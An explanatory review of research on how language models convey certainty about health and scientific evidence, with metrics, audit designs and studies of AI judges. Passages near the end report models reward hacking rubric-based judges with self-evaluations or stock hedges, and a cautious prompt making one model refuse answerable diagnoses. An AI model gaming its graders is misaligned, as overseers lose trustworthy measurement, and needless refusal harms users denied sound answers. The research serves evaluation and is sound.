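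To measure such changes, Belem and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mini compare each original with its rewritten version. Older software that scores one text at a time gave almost everything high scores and missed small differences. The model received both versions, labelled only Text A and Text B, and rated which expressed the main finding with more certainty on a five-point scale from "clearly A" to "clearly B", with "no clear difference" in the middle. It compared each pair twice, once in each order, and the pair counted as a tie if the model chose a different version each time.

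In a check of the AI judge, 129 people also judged which text sounded surer in 240 pairs. The judge's ratings had a correlation of 0.47 with the average human rating, while a typical person's had a correlation of 0.34 with the average of the others, so the judge is at least as good as one more human rater. But people agreed only weakly with each other, so the totals are more trustworthy than the rating of any one pair.

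Five models rewrote 397 scientific findings, once as a plain paraphrase and once in the style of *The New York Times*. They also rewrote 800 sentences from radiology reports, once as a paraphrase and once in simpler language for patients. Averaged across all four tasks, each model changed the certainty in 30% to 49% of its outputs. The highest rate on a single task was 75%, which came from one model writing in the news style and includes slight changes in both directions. Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it.

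Belem and colleagues also tested larger models on two of the tasks. The table gives the percentage of sentences in which each model raised or lowered certainty.

| Model | News: raised | News: lowered | Radiology paraphrase: raised | Radiology paraphrase: lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 23% | 21% | 21% | 5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15% | 31% | 16% | 3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50% | 25% | 20% | 9% |
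| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32% | 24% | 17% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 49% | 27% | 15% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50% | 20% | 16% | 3% |

Larger models were not consistently better. When writing news, GPT-5.4 lowered certainty twice as often as it raised it, so an instruction to add hedges would probably have made its stories less faithful. The style of science journalism explains part of the inflation, because phrases such as "scientists have discovered" express little doubt. But human journalists reporting the same findings changed the certainty in only 24% of cases. That comparison is rough, since the journalists may have had other information.

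Repeated rewriting made the problem worse for radiology text. When each model paraphrased its own output five times, the share of scientific findings with altered certainty levelled off after the first round, but increases in certainty kept accumulating in radiology sentences. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised certainty in 20% of the radiology sentences after one round and in 40% after five. One possible reason is that the radiology text contained about three times as many hedges per 100 words, so there were more hedges to lose. An assistant that summarizes a paper, condenses its notes and then simplifies the answer for a user is also rewriting its own output repeatedly, so it should check the final wording against the paper, not its notes.

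Prompts helped only partly. Belem and colleagues told the models to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and preserve the original certainty. With all three instructions, the share of altered sentences fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news. Only the instruction about certainty removed the tendency to overstate. The models then raised and lowered certainty about equally often, so they were about right on average but still wrong in some 40% of sentences. Being right on average is little help to a user who reads one answer. Belem and colleagues suggest having a second model compare each rewritten claim with its source and reject any that have changed, but they did not test this.

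Making a model's output less random is not a reliable fix either. The least random setting cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76% in Peters and Chin-Yee's study, but it increased changes in certainty, mostly upwards, in Belem and colleagues' study. The two studies measured different things, so both results may be right.

### Caution that disappears when people ask for advice

People often ask assistants what to do, not only what the evidence shows. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) tested how being asked what to do affects GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7. The six scenarios were about business, not health. In one, firms that adopted AI had labour costs 15% lower on average, but larger firms or those in certain industries might have been more likely to adopt it. In every scenario, the data were too weak to support a causal claim.

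Each model received each scenario ten times with an academic prompt and ten times with a request for management advice. An answer counted as cautious only if it named a specific problem, such as a confounder or the lack of a control group; a polite "please consider carefully" was not enough. Depending on the model, 91.7% to 100% of the academic answers were cautious, compared with 6.7% to 18.3% of the advisory ones.

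Nearly all the cautious advice came from one scenario, in which the user asked how to judge whether to adopt AI and 34 of 40 answers were cautious. In the other five scenarios, users wanted help with a plan or with presenting one to management, and only 1 of 200 answers was cautious. Okumura noticed this pattern after seeing the results, and one scenario is limited evidence for a general rule. Still, it suggests that the models lose caution when a user seems to have already decided, rather than whenever a question is practical.

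Okumura then asked the models to reconsider their advice "from the perspective of causal relationships". Between 71.4% (Gemini) and 100% (GPT) of the answers that had lacked caution then included it. The models could evidently identify the problems but had not mentioned them until prompted.

The academic prompt, unlike the advisory one, told the models to consider causal relationships, so part of the drop may reflect that instruction rather than the setting. All the prompts were in Japanese, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored every answer, including its own. Okumura checked 50 of the scores by hand and agreed with 90% of them.

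If the same thing happens with health questions, "Does Tylenol cause autism?" should be safer than "Help me explain to my sister why she should stop taking Tylenol", because the first asks about causation directly. An assistant can reduce the risk by assessing the causal evidence before it writes any advice. But all of Okumura's scenarios had weak evidence, so the experiment can't show whether a request to reconsider would also make models doubt well-supported claims, such as the link between smoking and lung cancer. A better test would include both kinds of claim.

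### How the question is phrased

In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether models draw different conclusions from the same studies when asked "Does this treatment work?" and "Does this treatment not work?" They wrote 6,614 pairs of questions about treatments covered by Cochrane reviews and gave eight models the abstracts of the relevant trials, so the models did not have to find or remember the evidence. Another model then classified each answer by whether it described the treatment as making the outcome higher, lower or no different, or described the effect as uncertain.

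When a model answered the same positive question twice, the two answers agreed on the direction of the evidence 76.2% of the time. When one question was positive and the other negative, agreement fell to 72.0%. Changing the phrasing lowered agreement by about four percentage points, but the answers differed in almost a quarter of cases even when the phrasing stayed the same. Some of those differences may be small, since "no difference" and "uncertain" counted as a mismatch.

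The effect was larger in conversations than for single questions. Yun and colleagues scripted four messages in which a user asked about a treatment, mentioned a friend's experience, drew a conclusion about whether to have the treatment, and thanked the model for its advice. Agreement was 78.4% when both conversations leaned the same way and 70.7% when they leaned in opposite directions, a gap of nearly eight points, compared with three points for single questions. In most models the gap tended to widen as the conversation went on, though GPT-5.1 was an exception. Using plain language instead of technical terms made no detectable difference.

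Unlike the other kinds of drift, this one has no fixed direction. The study measured whether answers agreed, not whether a hopeful question produced a more hopeful answer, although that is the most likely explanation for disagreements. An assistant might reduce this drift by rewriting the question neutrally before it reads the evidence. For example, it could change "My friend said it worked, so it's safe, right?" to "How does this treatment compare with a placebo for benefits and harms?" Yun and colleagues did not test this, and it would probably do less for the larger problem of answers that vary from one attempt to the next. Comparing several drafts before replying might help with that.

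### Doubts that never reach the user

An answer can also overstate the evidence by leaving out uncertainties. *Communication of uncertainties about recent cancer drugs in large language models* (Cherla, Naci and colleagues, 2025) began with the FDA's reviews of ten costly new cancer drugs, in which reviewers had identified 38 uncertainties in the trial evidence. For nine of the drugs, the reviewers questioned whether the results would apply to other patients. Some trials also had no comparison group.

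Four models mentioned between 5% and 11% of the uncertainties in the evidence when asked how well each drug worked, and 13% to 21% when asked directly whether anything was uncertain. Most of the models gave much the same vague list for every drug, which can't help a patient tell a well-tested drug from a poorly tested one.

Leaving out nine in ten of the FDA's concerns is hard to defend because its reviews were public, even though the models date from 2024 and a short answer about a drug's benefits can't include every concern. An assistant with search could open the regulator's review and report the one or two doubts that matter most for the decision. It should do this without being asked, because a user who doesn't know that a trial had no control group has no reason to ask about it.

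### Training a model to report its own doubts

Belem and colleagues suspect that training may contribute to certainty inflation, because people who rate answers tend to prefer decisive ones. They cite earlier research in which human raters penalised expressions of uncertainty. But raters' preferences can also make a model hedge more. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a model that describes images used 2.3 times as many hedges, such as "appears to be", after training on pairs of answers ranked by an AI judge. That count doesn't measure whether the hedges applied to the doubtful parts of the description.

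Several groups have trained models to choose hedges that match a measure of uncertainty. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, a 2025 paper, found that most models hedge unreliably by default and that explicit prompts or further training make their hedging more reliable.

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, used the model's own consistency as the measure. Their method works as follows:

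1. Ask the model the same question ten times.
2. For each answer, calculate the share of the other answers that don't contradict it.
3. Convert that share into a phrase. Between 55% and 70% becomes "likely", for example, and above 90% becomes "certain".
4. Rewrite the answer to include the phrase, and train the model on thousands of such examples.

The trained model can then hedge in a single attempt, without the ten samples. Scores for how well the wording matched the model's consistency rose from about 0.52 to between 0.71 and 0.79 for three small models, on a scale where 0.5 means the two are unrelated and 1 means they match perfectly. Accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points for the most fully tested model. The test questions were about facts such as who directed a film.

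In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) trained models to attach a confidence score to each sentence, rewarding them when the score matched their consistency across repeated answers. The models also predicted how well their scores would match. When an answer's scores matched better than average, an accurate prediction gave that answer more influence on training. A separate model then turned the scores into natural hedges.

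On a similar scale, this raised the score from 0.60 to 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.54 to 0.83 for Qwen3 8B, without lowering accuracy. The method of Eikema and colleagues reached 0.66 and 0.67 in the same comparison, and it cut Qwen3's accuracy from 55% to 38%. GPT-5 (0.61) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.70) are much larger but scored lower than the trained small models, even with prompts designed to improve their hedging. The gains extended to mathematics and science questions, but these also had known answers.

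### Rewards based on scoring rules

A consistent model can be consistently wrong, so another approach compares stated confidence with the right answer. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) explains that ordinary training on questions with known answers encourages guessing, because it rewards correct answers without asking how sure the model was. Damani and colleagues at MIT changed the reward so that the model also has to state a probability, *q*, that its answer is right. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula, in which *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

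reward = c − (q − c)²

Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right. If it states 100% confidence, it scores 1 when right and −1 when wrong, an average of 0.20. If it states 60%, it scores 0.84 when right and −0.36 when wrong, an average of 0.36, which is the highest average any stated confidence can give. The penalty in this score is a proper scoring rule, one that rewards honest probabilities, as the next section explains. A model that states its true chance *p* of being right scores *p*² on average, so it can also raise its score by finding better answers and can't succeed just by admitting ignorance.

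Damani and colleagues proved that, for certain scoring rules, the best strategy is to choose the most likely answer and state its probability correctly. The proof covers the ideal result, which training may not reach. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the idea by also using the confidence a model states in its reasoning. Both methods need known correct answers, which disputed health claims lack.

### Training on what readers conclude

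In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) define a model's text as well calibrated if people who rely on it make well-calibrated predictions. For example, of the answers readers are 70% sure of after reading the text, about 70% should be right.

The researchers first had Llama 2 7B write several paragraphs on the same topic. Another model merged these into one, adding statements of confidence that reflected how often each claim appeared, and the researchers trained Llama to write in this style. A simulated reader then used each new paragraph from Llama to assign probabilities to the possible answers to a related question. Llama's reward was the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the right answer. A probability of 80% gave a reward of −0.22 and a probability of 10% gave −2.30, so Llama received a much lower reward when it confidently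 misled the reader.

Both human and simulated readers made better-calibrated predictions with the trained model than with versions trained only to be accurate, and its accuracy was as good or better. The benefit carried over from trivia to science and biomedical questions and to biographies, at least with simulated readers. Llama 2 is long obsolete, but the idea still suits health answers because people interpret words such as "likely" so differently. But the biomedical questions had settled answers, so this too tested factual knowledge rather than how well a model conveys conflicting studies.

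### Training for the strength of evidence

None of these methods trained a model to match its wording to a rating of the evidence, and applying them unchanged to disputed health claims could do harm. Suppose a model answers "no" all ten times when asked whether acetaminophen in pregnancy causes autism. The method of Eikema and colleagues would teach it to express certainty because its answers are consistent, although the evidence supports only "probably not" for ordinary use. Conversely, a model that cannot reliably recall a large, conclusive trial of an obscure drug would learn to hedge the finding because of its poor recall, even though the evidence is strong.

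The closest attempt so far, described earlier, trained Qwen3 on laboratory results, but the benefits carried over only partly to a field left out of training.

A developer could adapt the approach of Band and colleagues by replacing the answer key with evidence grades from expert panels. The model would read a set of studies and write an answer for the public. A reader, human or simulated, would then judge how strong the evidence was for each claim, and the model would be rewarded when that judgement matched the panel's grade. Panels would have to supply the grades because the signals that Tayebi Arasteh found inside models depended too heavily on vocabulary to serve as a target. Panels fairly often disagree by one level, so a one-level miss should reduce the reward only slightly. The training set would need strong evidence of harm, strong evidence of no effect and weak evidence of both kinds.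 If it contained only weak evidence, the model could get the full reward by hedging every claim.

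## Measuring whether stated confidence matches the evidence

A developer who changes how a model hedges needs to check whether its answers have improved. Researchers have published many tests of model confidence, but the tests compare it with different things, so the same answer can pass one test and fail another.

### Three targets

In the invented glue solvent case, one study of 80 workers provided very low-certainty evidence that handling the solvent causes miscarriage. Suppose an assistant says "yes, it definitely does" whenever someone asks, and large studies later confirm the harm.

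- Calibration compares stated probabilities with how often the statements prove true. The assistant was sure and turned out to be right, so this claim improves its score.
- Evidence matching compares stated confidence with the experts' rating of the evidence at the time. The assistant fails badly, because it sounded certain on the strength of one small study.
- Faithfulness compares the wording with the model's internal confidence. The model gives the same answer every time, so by that measure it is confident, and "definitely" passes.

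For disputed health claims, evidence matching is usually the most useful target, because experts can rate the evidence long before anyone knows whether the claim is true. But it is only as reliable as their ratings. In 2000, an assistant that said hormone therapy "may" prevent heart disease would have matched the cohort evidence, but a later trial found no protection.

*Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024), a common source for the definition of faithfulness, gives each assertion in an answer two scores from 0 to 1, for how decisive it sounds and how confident the model is in it. Faithfulness is 1 minus the average gap between the two scores. If an answer makes two assertions that both sound 0.9 decisive, and the model's confidence is 0.9 in the first and 0.3 in the second, the gaps are 0 and 0.6 and the faithfulness is 0.7. The missing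 hedge on the second assertion lowers the score, and an unnecessary hedge would also lower it.

A plain average can overrate a model that is nearly always confident. If its confidence is 0.95 in nine assertions and 0.2 in a tenth, and it words all ten with a decisiveness of 0.95, it scores 0.93 even though it never hedges. Liu and colleagues therefore use a version that accounts for the level of internal confidence. Giving the two levels equal weight would lower this model's score to about 0.63. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) uses the same approach and stresses that faithfulness does not depend on whether the assertions are correct.

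### The Brier score and expected calibration error

Two common measures of calibration compare stated probabilities with known outcomes. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25. Researchers calculate the expected calibration error by grouping claims by stated probability and finding the gap in each group between that probability and the share of claims that proved true. They then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

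Suppose an assistant states 90% for five claims and 60% for five others.

| Stated probability | Claims that proved true | Sum of squared gaps | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 of 5 | 4 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.81 = 0.85 | 0.10 |
| 60% | 2 of 5 | 2 × 0.16 + 3 × 0.36 = 1.40 | 0.20 |

The Brier score is (0.85 + 1.40) / 10 = 0.225, and the expected calibration error is 0.15. An assistant that stated 60% for all ten claims would have a calibration error of zero, since six of the ten were true, but its answers would not help users tell the true claims from the false ones. Its Brier score would be 0.24, only slightly worse than the first assistant's.

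*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (Nazzal, 2026) reports both measures for a small model, GPT-4.1 nano. The model read 45 invented patient descriptions, each in three prompt formats, and chose between Alzheimer-type decline and cognitive problems caused by depression. Its Brier score was 0.077 and its calibration error was 0.151. In the 108 trials that had a right answer, it was correct 93.5% of the time but stated 78.4% confidence on average, so it was underconfident overall. However, it was overconfident in the nine of those trials where the evidence moderately favoured Alzheimer-type decline but included conflicting signs. It was correct in 44% of them and stated 73% confidence. Nine trials is a tiny sample, but it included five of the model's seven errors, and the overall scores did not show this overconfidence.

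### Why few disputed claims can't be scored this way

Calibration scores need many known outcomes. Suppose a perfectly calibrated assistant states 70% for each of ten unrelated claims. The number that prove true will be from four to nine about 96% of the time, so ten claims can hardly distinguish good calibration from bad. By a standard calculation, an evaluator needs about 170 claims for an 80% chance of detecting that only 60% of the "70%" claims are true.

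Disputed health claims seldom provide enough known outcomes to check a model's stated confidence against. Researchers may never establish whether ordinary acetaminophen use adds five autism diagnoses per 10,000 children. The claims they do settle are also unusual, because they tend to be ones that could be tested in a large trial. A model may also have seen the outcome in its training data, in which case the test measures its memory.

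### An audit, step by step

An audit of evidence matching avoids waiting for the truth. It could run as follows:

1. Choose claims at all four certainty levels, in roughly equal numbers. At each level, include claims that something helps, that it harms and that it makes no important difference. If all the evidence were weak, an assistant that hedged everything would look excellent.
2. Fix the expert rating before collecting any answers. Record the panel, the date and the exact claim that the grade applies to. If no panel has graded a claim, ask at least two trained raters to do so independently.
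3. Ask the assistant about each claim at least five times, in separate conversations and in the words a user might choose. Leave search on if users have it, and record the model's version and settings.
4. Note each answer's conclusion separately from its confidence. An assistant that is sure a drug is safe when good evidence shows harm has the direction wrong, which a confidence scale can't capture.
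5. Ask people to rate how sure each answer sounds, on a scale with the same four levels. They should not know which model wrote it or how experts rated the evidence. An AI judge can take over once its ratings match people's on a sample that covers all four levels.
6. Calculate the scores, and report them for each certainty level as well as overall. Report how much the repeated answers varied too, because a user sees only one of them.

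The judge that Belem and colleagues used agreed with people about as well as another person would, but it compared two texts side by side. An audit would rate each answer on its own, so the judge's agreement with people would need to be checked again for that task.

### Two assistants, two kinds of error

Eight claims are enough to show how the scoring works, but too few for a real audit. On the scale, 4 means high certainty and 1 means very low.

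| | Claims 1–2 | Claims 3–4 | Claims 5–6 | Claims 7–8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert rating | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Assistant A sounds like | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Assistant B sounds like | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The signed gap is the assistant's level minus the experts'. Assistant A is 1.5 and 0.5 levels too low on the stronger claims and 0.5 and 1.5 levels too high on the weaker ones, so its average signed gap is 0. Assistant B is right on the first two claims and one level too high on the other six, an average of +0.75. This score alone would favor A, even though A uses the same wording for every claim.

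Discrimination measures whether the assistant sounds surer about the better-supported claim in each of the 24 pairs whose claims the experts rated differently.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Average signed gap | 0 | +0.75 |
| Average absolute gap | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Pairs in the right order | 0 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| Tied pairs | 24 | 4 |
| Average absolute gap after the best constant correction | 1.0 | 0.25 |

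The last row shows why bias and discrimination need separate scores. A developer could fix most of B's error by making every answer sound one level less sure. That change wouldn't help A, which doesn't distinguish strong evidence from weak. The absolute gap alone would not reveal this difference because it combines both kinds of error.

Real models can resemble Assistant A. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) tested models on 300 sentences from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). IPCC scientists had labelled their confidence in each statement as low, medium, high or very high, and the models had to guess the label. On a scale from 0 to 3, Llama 3 8B had an average bias of −0.001, the smallest of any model tested, but it chose the right label only 41% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.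 Gemini 2.5 Pro had a larger bias, +0.07, but was right 49% of the time. Most models overestimated the experts' confidence, particularly for statements labelled low or medium.

Raising Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning allowance from zero to 384 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) increased its overconfidence on the climate statements from 6% to 21%. The models tested are old, but the result is a good reason to record the reasoning setting in an audit.

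The wording of a claim can also reveal its rating. When Lacombe and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 the whole list, it wrote a short program that guessed each label from words in the sentence, such as "medium" if the sentence contained "suggest". The program was right 40.7% of the time, compared with 36.2% for three educated non-experts. An auditor should therefore remove every hedge from the claims before asking about them.

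### Changing the evidence

In an evidence-swap test, auditors give the assistant two versions of a study that differ only in design and check whether the assistant's wording changes. Auditors can run tests like this without a settled truth or an expert panel.

Suppose the study concerns an invented supplement called velmarin, so that the model can't answer from memory. In both versions, kidney stones develop in 90 of 3,000 people who take it and 60 of 3,000 who don't, a relative risk of 1.5 (95% CI 1.09 to 2.07). In one version, a computer assigned people at random to velmarin or an identical placebo, and nearly everyone finished the trial. In the other, people chose whether to take it, and those who did were older. An assistant that answers "velmarin increases the risk of kidney stones" both times has ignored the design. Under GRADE, the trial would start at high certainty and the cohort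 study at low, so the assistant should say "may increase" for the cohort study.

The test also needs a control, because a model might change its wording whenever anything in the text changes. Auditors can change a detail that doesn't affect the strength of the evidence, such as the city where the researchers work, and the answer's confidence should stay the same. Each version must also be coherent, since a description of a cohort study that mentions a placebo would confuse readers.

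In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, where "faithfulness" means sticking to the supplied evidence, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) ran a related test that changed the treatment rather than the design. They took 203 questions and the trials behind them from MedEvidence, the test based on Cochrane reviews, and replaced the real treatment with a made-up word, an unrelated medicine, an everyday object or a toxic substance. Nine models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, mostly drew the same conclusions as before. One, for example, set out to compare the results in the "ladder" group with those of standard care. Even when the prompt encouraged scepticism, no model's rate of answering "uncertain" rose by as much as 13 percentage points on average.

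For a made-up word, the model should follow the trials because it has no other information. For mustard gas, its answer should have raised the possibility that something was wrong with the paper. The study therefore shows that these models gave too little weight to plausibility when given trial reports, but it can't show whether they detect a weak design.

Nazzal's patient descriptions came closer to testing that, because they varied the strength of the evidence. Average confidence was 85% when clear, strong evidence favoured one diagnosis and between 64% and 71% when the evidence was evenly balanced. With only two options, balanced evidence justifies 50%, so the model's confidence fell as it should have, but not far enough. The model did indicate in all 27 balanced trials that it needed more information.

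### Changing the question, and asking readers

Auditors can also reverse the framing, asking "Is this supplement safe?" in one conversation and "Is this supplement dangerous?" in another. Both answers should convey the same conclusion with the same confidence. Yun and colleagues found that answers often differed even when the question stayed the same. Auditors therefore also need to repeat the original question and count only the disagreement beyond what repetition produces as an effect of framing.

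The most direct test is to ask readers what they concluded. Researchers can randomly assign people to read an assistant's answer about either strong or weak evidence, with invented names for the treatments. They then ask how likely the effect is, how good the evidence is and what the readers would do. If the two groups reply similarly, the answers did not convey the difference, however carefully the assistant hedged. Unlike a rating of the wording, this test also captures the effects of length and order. It costs more because detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations takes about 100 readers per version.

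Combining evidence swaps with reader tests works well in practice. The swaps take few enough resources to run on every new version of a model, and reader tests can check a small sample of the answers.

### Words for likelihood and words for uncertainty

In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) tested how well nine models put probabilities into words. Each prompt contained 100 risk estimates, as if from a forecasting program, for an event such as a flood, a cancer diagnosis or a severe drug reaction. The model had to choose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the forecast was. Each set of estimates centred on a value from 5% to 95%, and some sets were more tightly clustered than others.

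The paper calls its main score "calibration", but the score measures whether a model uses stronger phrases for higher forecasts. A model loses points if it says "likely" for a forecast of 85% and "very likely" for one of 65%. It also loses points for phrases it never uses. In the terms of the audit above, the score mostly measures discrimination.

For likelihood, GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 out of 1, compared with 0.78 for the next best model, and gave the same answer every time it was given the same prompt. For uncertainty, GPT-5.4 scored 0.37 and no model scored above 0.40, because the models kept choosing middling phrases such as "somewhat certain". Stating the centre and concentration of the estimates in the prompt did not help, so arithmetic was probably not the main obstacle.

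Cerda-Mardini and colleagues also compared the likelihood phrases with ranges that experts had set. GPT-5.4 was off by 8 percentage points on average, while most of the other models were off by 24 to 41 points and tended to overstate the likelihood.

The low scores for uncertainty are harder to interpret. By the paper's formula, the standard deviation of the estimates was at most about 7 percentage points, so even the least certain forecasts were fairly precise. A model that never called a forecast "completely uncertain" may have been right, but it lost points for not using the phrase. When the researchers scored uncertainty by the spread of the estimates, GPT-5.4's result rose from 0.37 to 0.57. They acknowledge that some of the caution may have been appropriate.

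Even with those doubts, the gap between the two tasks matters because health answers have to express both the chance of an effect and the certainty of the evidence. A model that handles "likely" well may still express certainty poorly. However, the study used only the spread of a set of numbers, and judging whether a cohort study is trustworthy is harder.

### Searching for unhedged claims

An audit covers only the claims that someone thought to include. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent look for patterns in another model's behaviour. In one of their five tasks, Gemini 3.5 Flash searched for contested topics on which GPT-4o mini, a much older model, made claims without hedging. The instructions suggested questions such as whether seed oils cause inflammation and why Bronze Age societies collapsed.

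The search goes through these steps:

1. The agent proposes a topic on which the model may be overconfident.
2. It writes 20 natural questions on the topic, without telling the model to sound certain.
3. A program counts the hedges in each answer and marks the answer as unhedged if it finds none.
4. A statistical test checks whether the share of unhedged answers is above 33%.
5. The agent either gathers more evidence on the same topic or tries another, until it has asked 600 questions.
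6. A final calculation selects the topics to report, so that on average no more than 10% of them should be false alarms.

The last step matters because anyone who tests enough topics will find some that appear to have a problem by chance. At the usual 5% threshold, 40 topics without a problem would produce about two false alarms. Madras and colleagues checked each reported topic with 100 new questions. Their method reported 12.0 topics per search on average, of which 11.7 passed. When the agent instead asked GPT-4o mini to describe its own habits, the agent reported 7.5 topics, and fewer than one passed. An assistant's own account of when it hedges is therefore poor evidence of when it does.

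The 33% threshold is more debatable. It rests on the idea that a well-calibrated model should hedge at least 67% of the time on contested topics. But the researchers did not link the figure to any rating of the evidence, and "contested" covers very different cases. Strong evidence shows that vaccines do not cause autism, so a plain "no" is right every time, even though the public disputes it. When the evidence is very low-certainty, a model that hedged 67% of the time would still give a third of users a falsely confident answer.

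The threshold also affects what counts as a finding. With 100 questions, about 42 unhedged answers are enough to show a rate above 33%, so a topic can pass the check even if the model hedges most of its answers. Showing a rate above 50% would take about 59.

Counting hedges is also crude. A long answer with an overconfident main claim would count as hedged if it contained one "may" in a sentence about side effects. "Researchers haven't settled this" might count as unhedged if none of its words were on the list of hedging terms. Auditors could keep the search method but replace the threshold with an expected rate of hedging for each certainty level, close to zero for high certainty and close to 100% for very low, so that they find needless hedges as well as missing ones.

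### When the expert rating is doubtful

Trained GRADE raters often differ by one level, so even a perfect assistant would not match a single panel every time. A realistic target is the average gap between two careful teams' ratings of the same claims. An assistant whose average gap from a panel is no larger than that has done about as well as the test can measure.

The choice of grading framework is another source of disagreement. The same cohort studies can be rated "moderate" under the Navigation Guide and "low" under GRADE, so an assistant that says "probably" can be right under one and a level too high under the other. Auditors should choose one framework in advance, or score answers against both and accept any confidence level within the range of the two ratings. They shouldn't convert IARC's cancer groups into certainty levels without checking what the assistant claimed, because the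 groups concern only whether an agent can cause cancer. A confident answer about processed meat could match IARC's "carcinogenic" label and still overstate how well researchers know the size of the risk.

Ratings also go out of date. A 2023 rating of acetaminophen would predate the large Swedish, Japanese, Taiwanese and Hong Kong sibling studies, so an assistant that correctly became more confident after finding them would lose points. Lacombe and colleagues mention this problem with their own labels. Before each audit, someone should search for new studies on every claim and either update the rating or drop the claim.

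A test is contaminated when the model has already seen the answers. In the climate study, search raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 49% to 89%, and Lacombe and colleagues conclude that access to evidence may be the main bottleneck. But the IPCC prints the confidence label in brackets after each statement, so a search could have returned the label. The gain may therefore reflect the model's ability to find an expert rating rather than to judge evidence.

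Auditors who want to know what users receive should let the assistant find published ratings, since users benefit when it finds the right one. To test the assistant's judgement, they need unpublished ratings or claims that a panel graded after the model's training ended. Tayebi Arasteh found that the accuracy of smaller models' stated grades was close to chance, even when their activations carried some information about the assigned grades, so auditors shouldn't use a model's one-word grade in place of a rating of its full answer.

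### Judges that disagree

People take a long time to rate thousands of answers, so most large tests use an AI judge. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026) shows how much the choice of judge can matter. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, answered clinical questions, many of which lacked important information. They answered each question twice, once with an ordinary prompt and once with a prompt that told them to list missing evidence and avoid a definite conclusion if they had too little evidence.

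According to the main judge, GPT-5.4 nano, the cautious prompt cut the rate of unsafe overconfidence from 49.3% to 24.7%. Claude Sonnet 5's ratings of the same answers showed a drop of 13.1 percentage points, about half as large. Among all answers both judges rated, GPT-5.4 nano called 1,147 unsafe that Claude Sonnet 5 called safe, and the reverse happened only 15 times.

Doctors who didn't know the judges' ratings mostly agreed with the lenient judge. In a set chosen to include more unsafe answers, GPT-5.4 nano flagged all six that most of the doctors considered unsafe, but also 45% of the safe ones. Six is a small number, and Afrasyab founded the company that funded the study. Still, both judges' ratings indicated that the prompt helped, so an AI judge may be more reliable for comparing two versions of an assistant than for measuring how often either is overconfident.

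Human raters need checks as well. Afrasyab excluded one doctor's ratings from part of the study because that doctor had called 88% of the answers unsafe and given almost the same reason each time.

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) warns that raw agreement between judges overstates consistency when most answers fall into one category. For example, if two judges each label 90% of answers "moderately confident" at random, they will agree 82% of the time. The same paper found that adding more judges doesn't guarantee reliability. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) adds that a model may favour its own answers, so the judge should come from a different developer than the assistant.

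### Hedging to please the judge

A test becomes less reliable once developers train models to do well on it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes earlier work in which models learned to add long self-evaluations to their answers, which misled the AI judges scoring them. According to *RubricArmor* (2026), models can learn to meet the literal criteria in a scoring guide while the overall quality of their answers falls. If the guide gives a point for "acknowledges uncertainty", a model can earn it by ending every answer with "more research is needed", even when the evidence is strong, as it is that smoking causes lung cancer.

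The discrimination score gives some protection against hedging everywhere, because a hedge that appears in every answer can't improve the order of the claims. Including high-certainty claims in the test set also helps, since each needless hedge on them counts as an error. *RubricArmor* describes a training method that leaves out a random selection of the criteria at every step, so that the model can't tailor its answers to a fixed list. Developers should also keep some claims, and preferably one judge, out of training altogether.

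In Afrasyab's study, some prompts asked for the same headings as the cautious prompt, such as "evidence missing", but told the models to commit to a definite answer. The judge, GPT-5.4 nano, flagged 80% of those answers as overconfident, compared with 23% under the cautious prompt, so the headings alone were not enough to earn a good rating. An auditor can run a similar check on hedges by adding a stock phrase to overconfident answers and seeing whether the judge's ratings improve.

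A test of overconfidence will miss the harm done by too much caution. On cases with enough information for a diagnosis, the cautious prompt cut correct answers from 80.3% to 50.3% on average. GPT-5.5 dropped 2 percentage points, while Gemini 3.5 Flash dropped 58 because it usually declined to answer. A single AI judge scored these diagnoses too, so the exact figures are provisional. An audit that includes well-supported claims would detect a loss this large, since an assistant that won't confirm a well-established harm sounds far less sure than the evidence allows.
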